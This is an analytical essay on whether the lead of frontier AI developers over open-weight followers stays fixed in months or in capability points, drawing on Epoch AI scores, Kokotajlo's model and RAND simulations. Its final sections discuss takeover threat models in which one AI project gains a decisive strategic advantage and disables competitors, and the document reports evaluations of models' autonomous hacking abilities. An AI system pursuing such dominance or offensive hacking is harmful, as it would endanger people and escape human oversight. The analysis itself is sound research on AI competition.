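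Suppose seven-year-olds gain 40 points in a ten-month school year and fifteen-year-olds gain 8. A program that adds 4 points then equals one month of learning for the younger group and five months for the older. The older group's figure is larger because they normally take longer to gain 4 points, so it doesn't necessarily mean the program taught them five times as much. If normal progress almost stopped in the last year of school, a trivial gain could convert to years of learning.

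The slower progress of older pupils may itself depend on the scale. Seven-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds don't take the same test, so testers have to link a chain of increasingly difficult tests, which is called vertical scaling. Lewis describes it as the closest human counterpart to the ECI, and as notoriously difficult. Yearly gains shrink with age under some methods and grow under others, and there is little evidence about which method is right. Epoch has to do similar linking with about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, while a good school test can have hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils.

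A look-up avoids the problem of spacing here too. A ten-year-old who reads as well as the average twelve-year-old is two years ahead on any scale that ranks readers in the same order. The two years don't measure how much more that child can read than the average ten-year-old.

### When a gap is growing

The change in a capability gap between two dates is the leader's gain minus the follower's gain. If the follower stood still and the leader improved, the gap grew on every scale. If both improved and the leader stayed ahead, an order-preserving rescaling can make the gap either grow or shrink. It grows if the rescaling sufficiently stretches the top of the scale, where only the leader gained, and shrinks if it sufficiently stretches the bottom, where only the follower gained.

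Some scales are still more believable than others, and stating how much distortion would overturn a result at least gives people something definite to argue about. The measured gap rose from 2.95 ECI points for DeepSeek-R1 to 5.15 for Kimi K3, 18 months later. The gap did grow unless a point around 141 is worth at least 1.75 points around 160. Lewis suspects that newer tests exaggerate recent progress, which would be a distortion in that direction, but nobody has shown an effect that large.

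Comparing speeds over the same stretch of capability requires no such judgment. By Epoch's scores, the frontier took 443 days to go from DeepSeek-R1's level to Kimi K3's, and open-weight models took 542. The open models were slower over that stretch on any scale that ranks the models the same way, and their look-up lag grew by exactly the 99-day difference. That increase would be close to zero if DeepSeek-R1 had been one step lower on the staircase.

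For questions about what a gap means in practice, Lewis suggests arguing about specific things instead of general capability. Someone worried about cyberattacks can look at hacking tests, actual incidents and the price of insurance. None of these is a perfect measure, but the meaning of a change in any of them doesn't depend on how Epoch or CAISI spaces its scores.

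## Why a lead might stay fixed in months, in capability, or in neither

If a follower repeats everything the leader does after a fixed delay, the capability gap equals the delay times the leader's rate of progress. But the delay may change. Whether the lead stays fixed in months, in capability, or in neither depends on how the follower learns what the leader knows, and on whether that learning speeds up when research does.

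### Secret ideas and clock time

In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) even if AI progress was gradual and spread over many projects. One step in the argument was that the leading project would probably keep or lengthen its lead in time while everyone's progress sped up. By January 2021 he had concluded that this step was wrong because he had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead counted in clock time, as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

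Kokotajlo's toy model has several projects, each looking for new ideas. A project that discovers an idea either keeps it secret or lets everyone use it. Other projects can use a secret idea only if they discover it themselves. Each project makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If project X has 100 secret ideas and project Y has 10, X is 90 ideas ahead. If Y needs three years to have as many ideas as X has now, X is also three years ahead, and Y's catch-up time is three years.

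If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows, because having more ideas helps it find new ones faster. Its lead in time doesn't change. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating up a highway ramp, one of which entered three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches the highway three seconds after the first.

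He then supposes that the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research and discovers the rest itself. This is like a wind that pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the first car's acceleration. The distance between the cars now grows only slightly, but the time between them shrinks a great deal because the second car covers that distance faster and faster.

### The toy model at ten times the speed

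Suppose the leader has 1,000 ideas, up from 900 a year ago. The follower has 900 now, so it is 100 ideas and one year behind. If the leader's stock keeps growing by a ninth each year, it reaches 10,000 after about 22 years, and the leader is then gaining ideas ten times as fast as at the start.

Public ideas add the same number to both sides, so they don't affect the gap. Only the secret ideas do, and each project finds those in proportion to the ideas it already has. If the leader discovers a share h of its new ideas itself and keeps them secret, then

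gap after a tenfold speed-up = starting gap × 10^h

| Share of new ideas the leader discovers and keeps secret | Gap in ideas | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 12 months |
| 50% | 316 | 3.7 months |
| 10% | 126 | 1.4 months |
| 0% | 100 | 1.1 months |

With Kokotajlo's 10%, the gap in ideas grows by about a quarter, while the lead in time falls from a year to six weeks.

Complete secrecy keeps a lead fixed in months only if each project's speed comes from its own ideas. If a new kind of chip made both projects ten times as fast on the same day, the follower would reach the leader's 1,000 ideas in 1.2 months instead of 12.

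After the correction, Kokotajlo believed nearly the opposite of his original conclusion. If a project produces only a small part of the world's progress, its lead in time shrinks automatically as progress speeds up. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, and a big company can lobby for rules that hold back its competitors, but Kokotajlo thought forces like these would have to be very strong to offset the shrinkage.

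### Whether leaks speed up too

A reader of the review objected that, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, research might speed up far more than they do, and that a large stock of secrets would then be easier to build up.

The objection strongly affects which quantity stays fixed. Suppose the leader gains 100 ideas a year and keeps 10 of them secret for a year each, while the follower finds none of its own. The leader is then 10 ideas ahead, which is about five weeks of its progress. If research becomes ten times as fast but secrets still last a year, the leader is 100 ideas ahead, which is still about five weeks. If secrets also leak ten times as fast, the leader is only 10 ideas ahead, which is now less than four days of progress. So as research speeds up, the lead stays fixed in months if secrets take as long to leak as before, and in ideas if leaks speed up by the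 same factor.

Kokotajlo agreed with the reader and said something like this had been behind his 2019 argument. He expected it to make a difference but didn't know whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shrinking. AI may also make spying and hacking faster. The toy model can't settle this, because the speed of leaks is one of its inputs.

Another reader asked what happens if ideas in each field get harder to find. The reader expected progress to come in bursts, as each new field moved quickly at first and then slowed down, and expected different projects to get ahead in different fields. Kokotajlo also believed that ideas get harder to find but had not modeled it. If the reader is right, a single figure for the lead could hide the fact that different projects lead in different fields.

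### Copying methods and hiring people

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how companies can compete with leaders that have about ten times their computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. A company with far less computing power can try to invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' outputs.

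A poorer lab could get ahead only through better inventions, and Epoch AI doubts that poorer labs will invent faster. Testing ideas takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI and Google came up with many of the most important ones, including reasoning models.

Copying can keep a lead fixed in either months or capability. A method that its inventors publish in full reaches everyone on the same day, like the wind in Kokotajlo's analogy. But leading labs now publish much less, so followers have to work out the methods for themselves, which takes time. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) points out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

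A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. On one measure of accuracy, the team's system scored 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%. After OpenAI announced o1, several labs had reasoning models within months, and Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic needed only about two weeks to reproduce the method. Even a lab that understood a new method immediately would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it.

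These are all lengths of time, so this kind of copying tends to keep the lead fixed in months. But AI that helped followers reconstruct methods faster would shorten the delay.

Gan's model, in which the follower picks up about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, gives a similar result. For simplicity, suppose the follower's own research always runs at half the leader's pace. The gap then settles at the point where the knowledge that spreads makes up for the other half:

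gap = half the leader's monthly progress ÷ 0.106

The lead equals 4.7 months of the leader's progress, however fast the leader moves. If knowledge spread ten times as fast, the lead would settle at about two weeks.

Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that unpublished improvements spread mainly through employees changing companies. Researchers who leave take with them what their old company knew at the time. People probably won't change jobs ten times as often because research has sped up, so this also tends to keep a lead fixed in months rather than in capability. But researchers move to the leading company as well as away from it. Epoch AI found that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. If more knowledge moves toward the leader than away from it, its lead can grow in both months and capability.

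Copying from particular rivals is hard to detect in the data. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) predicts a new model's capability in a given area from the capability of the developer's previous model and that of the best rival. Each extra point for the rival was associated with a new model 0.08 points weaker (standard error 0.12), so there was no sign that strong rivals help other developers improve. Developers did improve more in areas where they lagged, but this seems to have had more to do with their own weak previous models than with strong rivals. The analysis also adjusts for progress common to all developers in each quarter, so it would miss the effect of ideas that reached everyone at about the same time.

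### Training on a leader's outputs

Epoch AI considers distillation the best explanation for how poorer labs keep up. Distillation might let them reach similar capabilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. It requires a modest amount of text. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

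Distilled models are usually weaker than the models they copy, especially when they are small. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 72%. A version distilled into a model with 32 billion parameters scored 62%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%. Distilled models may also do better on the benchmarks their makers had in mind than on other work. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that distillation can help a lab catch up much more quickly, but that Chinese labs' gains from the campaigns Anthropic described are very mixed.

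A follower that depends on distillation is behind for two reasons. Its model is somewhat worse than the one it learned from, and the leader has improved since releasing that model:

gap = shortfall of the copy + delay × leader's pace

Suppose the copy scores 2 points below the original and takes four months to make. If the leader gains 14 points a year, the gap is 6.7 points, or 5.7 months of progress. If the leader's pace doubles, the gap grows to 11.3 points but shrinks to 4.9 months at the new pace. The four-month delay now adds twice as many points, while the shortfall stays at 2 points, which the leader gains in half the time.

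The leader can lengthen the delay by holding back its best models. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI companies that wait before deploying new capabilities, which rivals can't see until deployment. A longer wait lets a company build a larger lead before its rival can respond. Holding models back also delays distillation, since a follower can't train on the outputs of a model it can't use.

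### More computing power

Better chips and algorithms make any given level of AI capability cheaper to reach. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an image classifier with 93% accuracy, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect, because more people can afford what only the leaders could afford before. But the leaders can also get more capability for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. If everybody benefits equally from the improvements, followers reach the leaders' old capabilities while the leaders move on to new ones.

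Suppose capability rises by the same number of points with each tenfold increase in effective computing power, which is raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A leader with the same methods as the follower but ten times the computing power then always stays the same number of points ahead. Faster progress in methods shortens the lead in time but doesn't change the gap in points. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability sixfold each year. At that rate, a follower whose computing power never grows would need 15 months to make up a tenfold disadvantage, or less than eight if methods improved twice as fast.

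Actual lags are shorter than 15 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of about three to seven months for open-weight models, depending on the date and the skill. Followers' computing power has been growing too, and distillation lets them do more with it. If distillation cut the computing power they need to a third, that alone would shorten the 15 months to eight.

The ratio of computing power can also change. Pilz and colleagues expected the biggest spenders to increase their spending faster than others, at least for a while, which would widen the gap in points. Some methods, such as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, also save more computing power in large training runs than in small ones, which favors the leaders even when everybody knows the method. A ceiling on useful performance reduces the leaders' advantage. Software for reading handwritten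 digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so extra computing power soon gave little advantage there.

In April 2026 Epoch AI tentatively judged that the computing gap between American and Chinese companies had not changed much, and thought this was why the capability gap hadn't either. It described the gap for open-weight models as a roughly constant lag. But by the reasoning above, a constant ratio of computing power keeps the gap fixed in capability points rather than in months. If the lag stays constant when frontier progress speeds up or slows down, copying must be part of the explanation. Epoch thought the gap between the two countries was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and might widen, because American companies were building enormous data centers while export controls limited Chinese companies.

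### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A leading company can run more copies of the best models and use them for research before anyone else has them. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought the resulting gains were perhaps noticeable but would probably become much larger within a few years. These gains could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of the leader's computing power to its rivals' stayed the same.

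*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates a probability of about 60% that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year through better software alone. It estimates a probability of about 20% for compressing more than ten years of progress into less than one.

How the lead changes depends on when followers can speed up too. If a follower speeds up just as much after its usual delay, the lead stays fixed in months, as it does between Kokotajlo's identical cars.

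A lead can grow in both months and capability if the follower has less computing power. Suppose a leader is four months ahead when it automates its research and triples its pace from 14 points a year to 42. The follower automates its research four months later but only reaches 21 points a year. One year after the leader sped up, the follower is 28 points and eight months behind. If the leader sells access to its best model, rivals could use it for their own research, which would speed up both sides and tend to shorten the lead in months.

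### RAND's model of two economies

These mechanisms can reinforce each other. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organization RAND, models two competing economies with separate gaps in technology, in deployment (how widely the economy uses AI) and in hardware. The leader begins with an advantage in all three that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change as follows:

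change in technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap − hardware penalty

change in hardware gap = e × income gap + f × hardware gap

The number a combines two of the mechanisms above. It is negative if the spread of knowledge to the follower has the larger effect, and positive if better AI speeding up its owner's research does. If a is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, the gap halves in about five years. The number b measures how much a country learns from using AI, and c measures how much the use of AI rises as AI improves. The hardware penalty applies when the leader's advantage in deployment is larger than its advantage in hardware. Learning then depends on how much deployment the hardware allows.

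Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio between the two economies. If the leader's technology grew by a steady percentage each year, a constant technology gap would therefore mean a constant lead in months. But in this model, the gaps stay constant only in a special case. Usually they either shrink toward zero or keep growing, so the lead isn't fixed in any unit.

A lead can grow even if knowledge spreads quickly. When hardware is plentiful and both a and d are negative, the gaps keep growing if b × c is larger than a × d. In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.2, so each gap would shrink by about a fifth a year on its own. But b and c are both 0.9, so b × c is 0.81, far more than the 0.04 for a × d. Using AI improves the technology, and better technology leads to more use, faster than the follower can catch up. Scarce hardware adds another loop, in which the leader's higher income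 pays for more hardware, which allows more deployment and learning.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The gaps eventually closed in about 21% of them. In 51%, the leader's income grew to at least 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Longer head starts made this second outcome more common. When investment responded quickly, it happened in 46% of the simulations with a three-month head start and 62% with a 24-month one.

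These percentages largely reflect the parameter ranges. The simulations drew *a* uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five eighths of the draws. In this model, the gaps always grow when *a* is positive. When *a* was negative, somewhat more than half of the simulations converged. Of all the simulations that reached a hundredfold income gap, 96% had a positive *a*. The results show what follows if better AI speeds up its owner's research faster than knowledge spreads, but they are not evidence that it will, and Sytsma doesn't offer them as forecasts.

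The value of *a* also largely determines whether a late response works. Sytsma reran the cases that had ended in a hundredfold gap, adding restrictions on the leader's technology and hardware once its income reached five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases where *a* was negative, but in only 6% of the cases where it was positive.

The model also assumes that AI can do all human work and that the catch-up rates never change. Sytsma notes that if the follower caught up faster when it was further behind, the gaps that grow without limit in the model would instead level off at some very large size.

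## What measured leads have done since 2023

On Epoch AI's trend lines, the frontier's pace rose from 6 points a year to 14 in September 2024, which allows a rough test of whether leads stay fixed in months or in points. If open-weight models trail the frontier by a fixed number of months, the gap in points should have grown to about 2.3 times its old size. If they trail by a fixed number of points, the lag in months should have shrunk to a bit under half.

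### The best open model at each date

Epoch AI's scores of September 1, 2026 give both measures. Each row shows a model that was the best open-weight model on its release date, with its lag found by look-up.

| Release | Open-weight model | Gap, in points | Time lag, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3-70B | 5.1 | 13.2 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1-405B | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
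| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (update) | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 6.9 | 5.7 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

Both columns vary widely, and they often rank the models differently by how far behind they were. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had nearly twice Llama 3-70B's gap but a quarter of its lag.

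The oddest entry is Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released on July 23, 2024. The day before, the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, was 4.7 points and 16.3 months behind the frontier. Meta's model scored 3.6 points higher, which cut the lag to 1.1 months. The lag fell so much because Qwen2-72B had scored just below GPT-4, from March 2023, and the frontier had barely moved for a year after GPT-4, so a modest gain in points was enough for open models to pass more than a year of releases.

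### Averages before and after the speed-up

Release days flatter the follower, because its lag is shortest on the day it releases something. Averaging the same scores over every day removes that advantage:

| Period | Average gap, in points | Average lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| April 18 to September 11, 2024 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| September 12 to December 31, 2024 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| 2025 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
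| January to August 2026 | 8.7 | 6.5 |

Since September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the gap has averaged 6.9 points and the lag 5.3 months. Compared with the five months before that date, the gap has more than doubled, as expected if the lag were fixed, but the lag has also halved, as expected if the gap were fixed.

The claims that the delay in months and the gap in points stayed constant can't both be right. At the new pace, a delay of 10.3 months would have meant a gap of about 12 points, and a gap of 3.2 points would have meant a delay of under three months. The real figures are between these values. Both claims can look successful only because the frontier's pace changed by more than the trend lines suggest. The 10-month lags measured in mid-2024 included part of the slow year after GPT-4.

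The choice of starting date matters just as much. When GPT-4 came out, the best open-weight model was Meta's LLaMA-65B, 16.5 points behind. If the "before" period starts there instead of in April 2024, its average gap is 9.1 points, and the gap has shrunk since the speed-up instead of doubling. (The lag for 2023 is harder to look up, because the September table leaves out models from before that year. Epoch's older scores for GPT-3.5 suggest that it was at least a year, and more than two by early April 2024.)

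### How long each record lasted

The same scores also give the catch-up time, which is how long each frontier record stood before an open-weight model matched it. This measure doesn't depend on how far apart the scale places the models.

GPT-4's record lasted 16.3 months. The next four, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lasted between 2.3 and 5.7 months, and the five averaged 6.5 months. The ten records from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex lasted between 3.8 and 9.4 months and averaged 6.7 months.

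On this count the delay looks fixed, with no sign of the halving that a fixed capability gap would produce. But the two averages agree only because GPT-4 is included. Without it, the earlier average drops to 4.1 months, and open models have taken longer to catch up since progress sped up. The later average may also be a little too low, because it leaves out records that still stood on September 1, such as GPT-5.4 Pro's, which had lasted 5.9 months by then.

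GPT-4 is an unusual case to base a conclusion on, because in early 2023 few companies were trying to build large open-weight models, and those that were had started far behind. The best open-weight score rose by about 14 points a year from LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to Llama 3.1-405B, and by about the same amount a year over the next two years, to Kimi K3.

The follower's pace hardly changed over these two periods, although the leader's more than doubled. Under both hypotheses, the follower should have sped up, either at once or after the delay. Most likely, open-weight developers spent the first period making up for a late start and the second keeping up with a faster frontier. The low end of the index may also exaggerate the early gains; Epoch AI's 90% interval for LLaMA-65B is more than 12 points wide.

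### What a few releases can show

The record supports neither a fixed time lag nor a fixed capability gap. The lag was 16 months for GPT-4 but just over four months for o1-mini, which DeepSeek-R1 passed. The gap has ranged from 1 point to more than 16. Since late 2024, the lag has averaged roughly four to seven months, and the gap roughly 5 to 9 points. While the frontier advances at a steady 14 points a year, these averages are equivalent, so more data from such a period can't distinguish between the two hypotheses.

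We have seen only one change of speed, and only one follower group during it. A single release can also reverse the apparent trend. On July 15, 2026, the gap was 10.5 points and the lag was 7.9 months, and anyone plotting the previous year would have concluded that open models were falling steadily behind. The next day, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and the gap fell to 5.2 points and the lag to 4.4 months.

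The record is least complete for the most recent period. In October 2025, the best open-weight model with a score on Epoch AI's index was the May update of DeepSeek-R1, more than 10 points below GPT-5. Epoch warned that this probably overstated the gap, because it had too few results for several newer open models. It has since scored Qwen3-235B Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, both of which had been released by then. On the September 2026 scores, the gap at the end of October 2025 was 5.3 points, about half the earlier figure.

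Another change of speed would be a better test, because open-weight developers are no longer newcomers. If the whole frontier doubled its pace to 28 points a year, the gap would grow to about 12 points if the lag stayed at 5.3 months, while the lag would shrink to about three months if the gap stayed at 6.9 points. A year or so of releases would be enough to distinguish the two.

### Published averages and separate benchmarks

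Epoch AI's published averages look steadier than the scores behind them. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found an average gap of 7 points and an average lag of about three months. For early 2026, it found 8 points and four months. Comparing these pairs can't be used to test how the speed-up affected the lead, because the first pair covers both the slow period and the fast one. The 90% interval for the first gap, 0 to 14 points, is also consistent with almost any history of the gap, and the two pairs use different kinds of average.

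A 2026 study measured gaps separately on 17 benchmarks instead of using a composite score. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones in January 2025, so each of those shared thresholds counts as a gap of 4.3 months. About 110 such crossings passed the study's checks for missing models.

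Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions developers are less able to train on. On both sets, the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. The agreement between the two sets is better evidence of this trend than either set alone, though some of the 2023 and 2024 scores came from the developers.

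Training on public tests is the obvious explanation for the difference, but hosting is another possible one. People who run private tests often use outside hosting companies for Chinese open models so that the questions don't reach the developer, and these companies sometimes run a model slightly badly. That would make open models look further behind than they are.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows nearly the opposite history. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on this index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, then narrowed to between 2 and 3.5 months. The peak comes from matching DeepSeek-V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which was ten months older. Epoch's index puts DeepSeek-V3 6.6 points above Claude 3 Opus and ahead of every model released before o1-mini.

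Epoch's index seems more reliable here. Artificial Analysis built the current version of its index around today's hard tests, on which older models score near the bottom, and it warns that their order there is noisy. But the recent lags on that index don't have this problem, and they are still shorter than Epoch's. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also found that the gap had narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months on outside data. Whether open models have been catching up or falling behind therefore depends on the index, and on whether the comparison starts before or after DeepSeek-R1.

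### Six lags for one model

GLM-5.2 has probably had more independent comparisons than any other open-weight model. Depending on the comparison, it matches closed models released three weeks to seven months earlier.

| Comparison | Closed model or models matched | Lag, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim, for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 0.6 to 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
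| CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.3 |
| AISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | 6.1 |
| Epoch's index | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 |

CAISI and Epoch give nearly the same lag because GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro came out less than a month apart. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index is much shorter, and random error in Epoch's score can't easily explain the difference. With the other scores held fixed, the look-up gives a lag of 8.3 months at the bottom of GLM-5.2's 90% interval and 6.1 months at the top.

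The choice of tests can explain this split. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. The same analysis found a similar split for Kimi K3, which lagged by 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's.

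In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 was level with Claude Opus 4.8 on difficult science questions but fell behind on programming. It got 91% right on GPQA Diamond, a public science test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, it scored 75% to Opus 4.8's 87%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another language, it scored 42% to Opus 4.8's 61% and GPT-5.5's 78%. CAISI also found it significantly weaker on PortBench than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old, so Z.ai's claim about coding doesn't seem to carry over to unfamiliar problems.

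Poor hosting is unlikely to explain the result. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with Z.ai's recommended settings, and first reproduced Z.ai's results on two benchmarks. It also used Z.ai's preferred prompt for the mathematics tests; scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

The same pattern had appeared the previous autumn. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking slightly outscored GPT-5 on problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, 93% to 92%, so it had no lag on that test. On SWE-Bench Verified it scored 56%, compared with 67% for Claude Opus 4, which was released more than five months earlier.

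CAISI and Epoch can also disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026 and GLM-5.2 about six months behind in June. On Epoch's scores, the best open model's lag grew from 5.0 months in late April to 6.9 in mid-June.

### Hacking

Lags in hacking ability have been in about the same range as lags in general capability. AISI puts GLM-5.2's lag at 4 to 7 months, and the lower figure is better supported. It comes from short tasks, on which GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty. The upper figure comes from simulated network attacks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It is also hard to tell whether a model that stalls partway through an attack lacks the hacking skill for the next step or just loses track of a long task.

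In October, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months, using a newer model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and a version of its index made from hacking tests. Compared with AISI's earlier range, this estimate might suggest that the lag had stopped shrinking, but the tests differ too much to be sure.

Kimi K3's gap to the most capable American models has been measured directly, but not in months. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested models on AISI's 32-step network attack. GLM-5.2, previously the best open model, reached step 11 on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 was well ahead of GLM-5.2 but further behind the American models.

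On a second test, models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The most capable models ran code of their own choosing, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 never did. Yet Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI take this to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it has initial access.

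Similar lags appear in skills very different from hacking. Epoch AI found open models about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, so at the average pace, seven months corresponded to about 36 percentage points.

A lag of this size can still leave the follower with dangerous abilities. At the end of October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

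## Which unit matters for whether power stays spread out

Many people conclude from the short lags between AI models that no single company or country will be able to dominate the others. Whether they are right depends on how much of an advantage a few months of progress gives.

### The argument from short lags

In August 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that the leading models had similar benchmark scores and kept overtaking one another. He took this as evidence against predictions that one model would improve itself so fast that it left the rest behind. In the post, which Marginal Revolution reprinted in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks quoted the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who expected "a balance of power between various human/AI fusions" because many groups had models of similar ability. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)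 quoted Sacks's caveat that the situation could change.

Naam, in *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, made a similar argument in months. Naam put open-weight models perhaps three months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, counted 14 changes at the top of the rankings in a year, and expected a world of many competing AIs. Written out, the argument is:

1. The nearest followers are only a few months behind the leader.
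2. Nobody can get far ahead in a few months.
3. To dominate the others, an actor has to be far ahead of them.
4. Therefore nobody can dominate.

The measured lags support the first premise, at least for released models. But these are lags between models, not between their owners. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its abilities, but not the data centers to run a million copies. The companies that keep overtaking one another at the top are also mostly American, and one government could take control of several of them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalize any project on their territory that seemed close to superintelligence.

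The second premise relies on converting time into capability, so whether it is true depends on how fast models improve. At 14 ECI points a year, a five-month lead is worth about 6 points. At ten times that pace, it would be worth nearly 60. Sacks avoids this conversion by comparing capabilities directly, but that comparison only describes the gap in August 2025.

Sacks also wrote that open models provide 80 to 90% of the capability at 10 to 20% of the cost. The cost figure is meaningful because price has a true zero. The capability figure would need a scale that has one too, and the ECI does not. In July 2026 Kimi K3 had 97% of Claude Fable 5's ECI score. Subtracting 140 from every score would change none of the index's predictions, but it would lower that figure to 77%.

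Naam adds that no company had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress. METR's November estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of Anthropic's speed-up suggests this may be changing, though rivals with nearly equal models may have gained almost as much.

### Lags and the length of a takeoff

Bostrom compared the lag between projects with the length of the takeoff, the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. If the takeoff takes days or weeks and the second project is months behind, the first will finish before the second starts. If it takes decades, many projects will be going through it at once. Both are lengths of time, so comparing them doesn't require a scale of capability.

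For typical lags, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important. The second country followed the first after very roughly:

| Technology | Lag, in months |
|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 |

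Bostrom concluded that two projects would almost never go through a fast takeoff at the same time, but that several probably would go through a slow one together. He thought either outcome was possible in a takeoff of intermediate length.

He then added a step missing from the optimistic argument, which is that even if several projects advance at the same time, one may dominate if it is far enough ahead in capability at the end. In his example, a takeoff lasts a year and the second project is six months behind. Progress is slow until the crossover, the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and very fast after that.

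| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Human level | Month 0 | Month 6 |
| Crossover | Month 9 | Month 15 |
| Strong superintelligence | Month 12 | Month 18 |

The lag is six months throughout, but when the leader has a superintelligence, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and enough time to disable its competitors. The result depends on his assumption that most of the gain comes in the last quarter of the climb. If progress were even, the follower would be halfway up.

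Bostrom also doubted that copying would always stop the leader from pulling away. A follower that is far enough behind may be unable to use the leader's discoveries, just as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider ahead. Copying is a major reason today's lags are short, so a gap that grew large enough could become harder to close.

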